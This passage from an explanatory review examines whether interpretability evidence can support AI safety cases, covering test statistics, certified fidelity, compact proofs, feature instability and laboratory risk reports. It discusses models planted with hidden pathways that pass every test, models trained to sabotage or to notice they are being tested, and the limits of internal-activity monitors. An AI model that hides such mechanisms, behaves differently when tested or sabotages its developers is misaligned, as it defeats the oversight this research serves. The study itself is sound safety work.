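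The claim about new kinds of request needs its own tests, such as the method Huang and colleagues used to predict whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs. A good score on the original requests only makes it reasonable to try those tests.

Successful swaps provide almost no evidence, however, that the network contains no dangerous mechanism. The 10% of swaps that failed might involve a second mechanism. Even if every swap had succeeded, the network could contain a mechanism that none of the tested requests activates. Liu and Chen planted such pathways in language models, and the models behaved as before on every test prompt. To support a claim of absence, researchers have to show that they would probably have found the mechanism if it existed, and interchange intervention accuracy doesn't measure that.

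### Three million tests

One way to search is to run many tests and see whether any of them fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, researchers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%. After 3,000, the bound is one in a thousand, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million tests. If one of them fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and researchers need about 4.7 million tests in total to restore it to one in a million.

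One in a million may still be too many. If people send a model a billion prompts, that rate allows a thousand failures.

The bound also holds only for the distribution that the tests came from. If no kind of prompt is more than r times as common in real use as in the tests, the failure rate in real use is at most r times the tested bound. If one rare kind of prompt becomes a thousand times more common, a bound of one in a million becomes one in a thousand. If real use includes a kind of prompt that never appeared in the tests, r has no limit and the tests give no bound. The bound doesn't cover someone searching for a prompt that makes the model fail, because that person isn't drawing prompts at random.

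Researchers test an explanation by counting mismatches between the algorithm and the network. Some mismatches are harmless, though, and the network can give a harmful answer even when it matches the algorithm. Researchers could count harmful answers directly with just as many tests, so an explanation saves work only if it helps them decide where to look or lets them draw conclusions about inputs they haven't run.

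### Certificates for people who check early

Researchers often check their results partway through testing, say after 100 tests and again after 500, and stop when the score seems good enough. An ordinary 95% interval isn't valid in this case, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky result. Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* instead uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every test. There is a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true value, however often researchers check.

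The sharper of the two versions works like a series of bets. To test whether the mismatch rate could be m, an imaginary gambler starts with $1. After n swaps, the gambler has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(B_t - m)\big)$$

Here B is 1 if a swap produces a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the bet the gambler chooses before seeing the result. If the true rate is m, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. So if the gambler reaches $20, we can rule out m.

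Being able to stop early roughly doubles the number of swaps needed. Asiaee limits λ to between −½ and ½, so if no swap fails, the gambler's money can grow by a factor of at most 1 + m/2 per swap, where m is the mismatch rate to be ruled out. Ruling out a rate of 10% therefore takes at least 62 swaps, compared with 29 when the number is fixed in advance. For very small rates, the bound after n swaps is about 6/n instead of 3/n, so a bound of one in a million takes about six million swaps.

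Asiaee tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits, using a high-level model that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each swap replaced about a tenth of those units, the model's estimated accuracy was 99.0%, and 64 tests were enough to certify that it was at least 90%. The simpler version of the method, which ignores how much the results vary, needed 1,141 tests. When each swap replaced about half of the units, the same model's estimated accuracy fell to 68.9%, too low to certify at 90%.

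Asiaee also certified circuits for the sentences about Mary and John. Each test copied the activations of a circuit's heads from a normal run into a run on an altered sentence, and measured how much of the right name's lead this recovered. A circuit of 13 heads needed 102 tests to certify an average recovery of at least 90%, and a circuit with only three name mover heads needed 110. The two circuits explain very different amounts of how GPT-2 finds the name, but the certificates don't show this difference.

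These certificates assume that the score has a fixed range and that researchers state the distribution of inputs and swaps beforehand and draw the inputs independently. Each certificate covers only one explanation. Researchers who try 100 circuits and report the best one can correct for this by allowing each a 0.05% chance of error instead of 5%, which raises the 3/n of a fixed test to about 7.6/n. Asiaee adds that a certificate shows only how well researchers have estimated a score, and the score may be a poor measure of whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure.

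### Proofs that assume the worst

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has run. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn explanations into proofs for 151 very small networks built like language models. Each network reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

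The explanation is that the network gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. If the input is 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets 3.4/6.4, or 53%, of the attention, so the network mostly copies the 50.

Gross and colleagues wrote programs that compute a lower bound on a network's true accuracy from its weights, and proved that the bound always holds. If the explanation doesn't cover some part of the network, the program calculates the bound as if that part reduced accuracy as much as possible. Testing a circuit by replacing such parts with averages is more lenient.

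The explanation makes the proof shorter because the program has fewer cases to check. For example, Gross and colleagues prove that the network must be right about the input 3, 10, 60, 20 if it is right about all the simpler inputs that combine 60 and 20 with at most one of the other two numbers. In other proofs, they went further and replaced the network's attention pattern with a simple rule based on size.

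| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the rest of the explanation as well | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks and their real accuracy are the same in every row, but we can prove less about that accuracy when the proof relies on a simplified description.

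The missing refinement in the last row shows how this happens. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another part subtracts y, where y can be any value from 0 to 10. The two cancel, so the total is always 0. If we bound each part separately, the first adds at least 0 and the second adds at least −10, so we can prove only that the total is at least −10. This bound allows for y being 0 in one part and 10 in the other, which can't happen. The refinement moves most of the second part's dependence on y into the first before bounding them.

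In another proof, Gross and colleagues simplified a connection that barely affects the networks' answers and used a crude bound on the error. The proved accuracy fell to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

Small errors also add up. If 100 components each have an error of 1 in a random direction, the total error is usually around 10 because most of the errors cancel, but a proof that can't rule out the worst case has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues expect this to be a serious problem in larger networks, since there may be no short explanation of why the errors cancel. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for guarantees about typical cases.

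Networks whose attention followed the simple rule more closely also tended to get better bounds from proofs of the same length. The quality of a bound can therefore serve as a measure of faithfulness, and *Evaluating Explanations* recommends it for comparing explanations found by other methods. Leaving out the difficult parts can raise an explanation's interchange intervention accuracy, but it doesn't improve the bound, because the proof assumes the worst case for those parts.

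A proof used in a safety case would also need an exact definition of success, which exists for "the largest number" but not for "a harmless answer". Even then, a proved average accuracy of 95.3%, which would be impressive for a large language model, would still allow failures on almost one input in 20.

### Later work on proofs

Researchers have since applied formal methods to larger models by proving narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) combines automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study sparse autoencoders and transcoders, the simplified networks that researchers read features from.

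Ladner and Althoff first replaced single words with synonyms and checked how many of the 20 most active features stayed the same. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, only about 8 or 9 did in the worst layer. For other combinations of model and tool, roughly 11 to 16 did. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about 2 stayed the same for GPT-2's autoencoder. These figures come from the worst rewordings they found, so there may be worse ones.

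To get a guarantee, they defined a region of activations covering a set of rewordings and computed a limit on how far the simplified network could differ from the original within it. The limit was large in GPT-2's later layers. They then retrained the autoencoder for one layer with the proof in mind, which reduced the limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to remain active.

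The instability comes only partly from the autoencoder, since GPT-2 itself predicts a different next word after 21% of the one-word changes. An accurate description of an unstable model should change when the model's predictions do. The guarantees also cover only one layer at a time, because current methods can't follow a whole region of inputs through every layer of a language model. They come much closer to showing that a description is accurate within those limits than to showing that the model is safe.

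### Interpretability in laboratories' risk assessments

AI companies have started to publish arguments that resemble safety cases. Anthropic showed the unredacted text of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) to an internal stress-testing team and to METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* cites interpretability as one of several sources of evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goals. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of the model. Anthropic thinks this would probably have revealed harmful goals active in many contexts, but doesn't think it would have caught goals active only in contexts nobody studied.

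Anthropic has also tested its auditing methods on models that researchers had deliberately misaligned, which directly measures how often an audit would miss a problem. An automated auditor found the problem in 7 of 10 models instructed to behave oddly. In another exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag two normal ones. Most of these methods examine behavior rather than internals.

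Detecting three out of three is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the three models were a random sample, the true detection rate could be as low as 37%, because an auditor with that rate would detect all three about 5% of the time. They weren't a random sample, though. Researchers hadn't trained these models to hide the sabotage, and Anthropic notes that it hasn't repeated all of its exercises with its most capable models.

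Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is an assurance case with eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting a wide range of situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four supporting claims cover experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, the training of the current models, and the alignment assessment. In a separate claim about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic argues only that the expected harm is low. It lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

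*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely. A full account of how a model works has proven difficult, and Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to investigate actual misbehavior. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so people may learn less from reading what a model writes. Anthropic now runs monitors based on the model's internal activity, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

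Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar change at Google DeepMind, where the team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where it can measure progress. Cammarata is more optimistic about full understanding, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that most neurons are understandable even in very large models. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, explanations should become more complete, but understanding neurons one by one still doesn't rule out a dangerous combination of them.

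### Independent evidence or false confidence

The best argument for using partial explanations in a safety case is that they can reveal things other methods miss. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool in which one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the descriptions can be informative without being entirely true.

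Anthropic used this tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, to look for signs that the model recognized when it was being tested. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that the tool found such signs more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those, the model never mentioned a test in its own writing, so reading its output alone would have missed the signs. The tool also gave readings of up to about 4% in ordinary use, so a result just above 5% means little. But the readings changed as expected when researchers made the tests more realistic. The tool also helped trace unexpected answers in Russian to badly formatted training data, which people can check without trusting the tool.

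Suppose behavioral tests miss 10% of dangerous mechanisms and an interpretability investigation misses 50%. If their misses are independent, both will miss a mechanism only 5% of the time. So adding a method that fails half the time can still halve the risk of missing a dangerous mechanism. But the investigation adds nothing if it misses everything that the behavioral tests miss.

With the same numbers, partial understanding could make things worse. If a reassuring investigation leads people to cut back on behavioral tests, and the shorter tests miss 40% of mechanisms, the two methods together miss 20%, twice as many as the original tests missed alone.

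Ladner and Althoff give an example of how the reassurance could be wrong. For one request, the most active features concern growing a pathogen, and someone who reads them would block the request. After a small change in wording, the most active features concern workplace culture, and the same person would let it through, even though neither the request's meaning nor the model has changed. An auditor who also read the request would be less likely to make this mistake.

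More detailed explanations aren't always more useful. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* discusses Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized when it was being tested. Steering, a simple technique that adds a direction to the model's activations, worked better than more complex methods in that work. People who worry about false confidence can accept tools like this, because they can judge steering by its effects without believing that it explains the model.

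Both sides can agree that findings of danger and safety need different standards. If a partly faithful explanation points to a dangerous mechanism, researchers can investigate further, and a false alarm wastes some of their time. If it doesn't, they need to know how often the method would have missed such a mechanism. Tests on deliberately misaligned models currently provide the most direct evidence of this miss rate, though the models whose safety is in question may be harder to interpret than those built for testing.

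In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that people can now produce a convincing safety case without understanding the system, partly because AI can write the documents. They use Elgin's idea of felicitous falsehoods, and ask whoever prepares a safety case to list its simplifications and show that each is true enough for the decision. "The model refuses because it recognizes danger" might be true enough for deciding what to test next, but not for removing a safeguard. The decision-maker must also record what they don't understand and whether it matters.

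Barrett and colleagues propose testing a decision-maker's understanding by asking them to explain the argument, reason with it, predict what the system will do, challenge the case and revise it when new evidence arrives. They worked through the method for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code, and found that looking for weak simplifications led them to change the system's design as well as the argument. They haven't yet given the tests to a real decision-maker.
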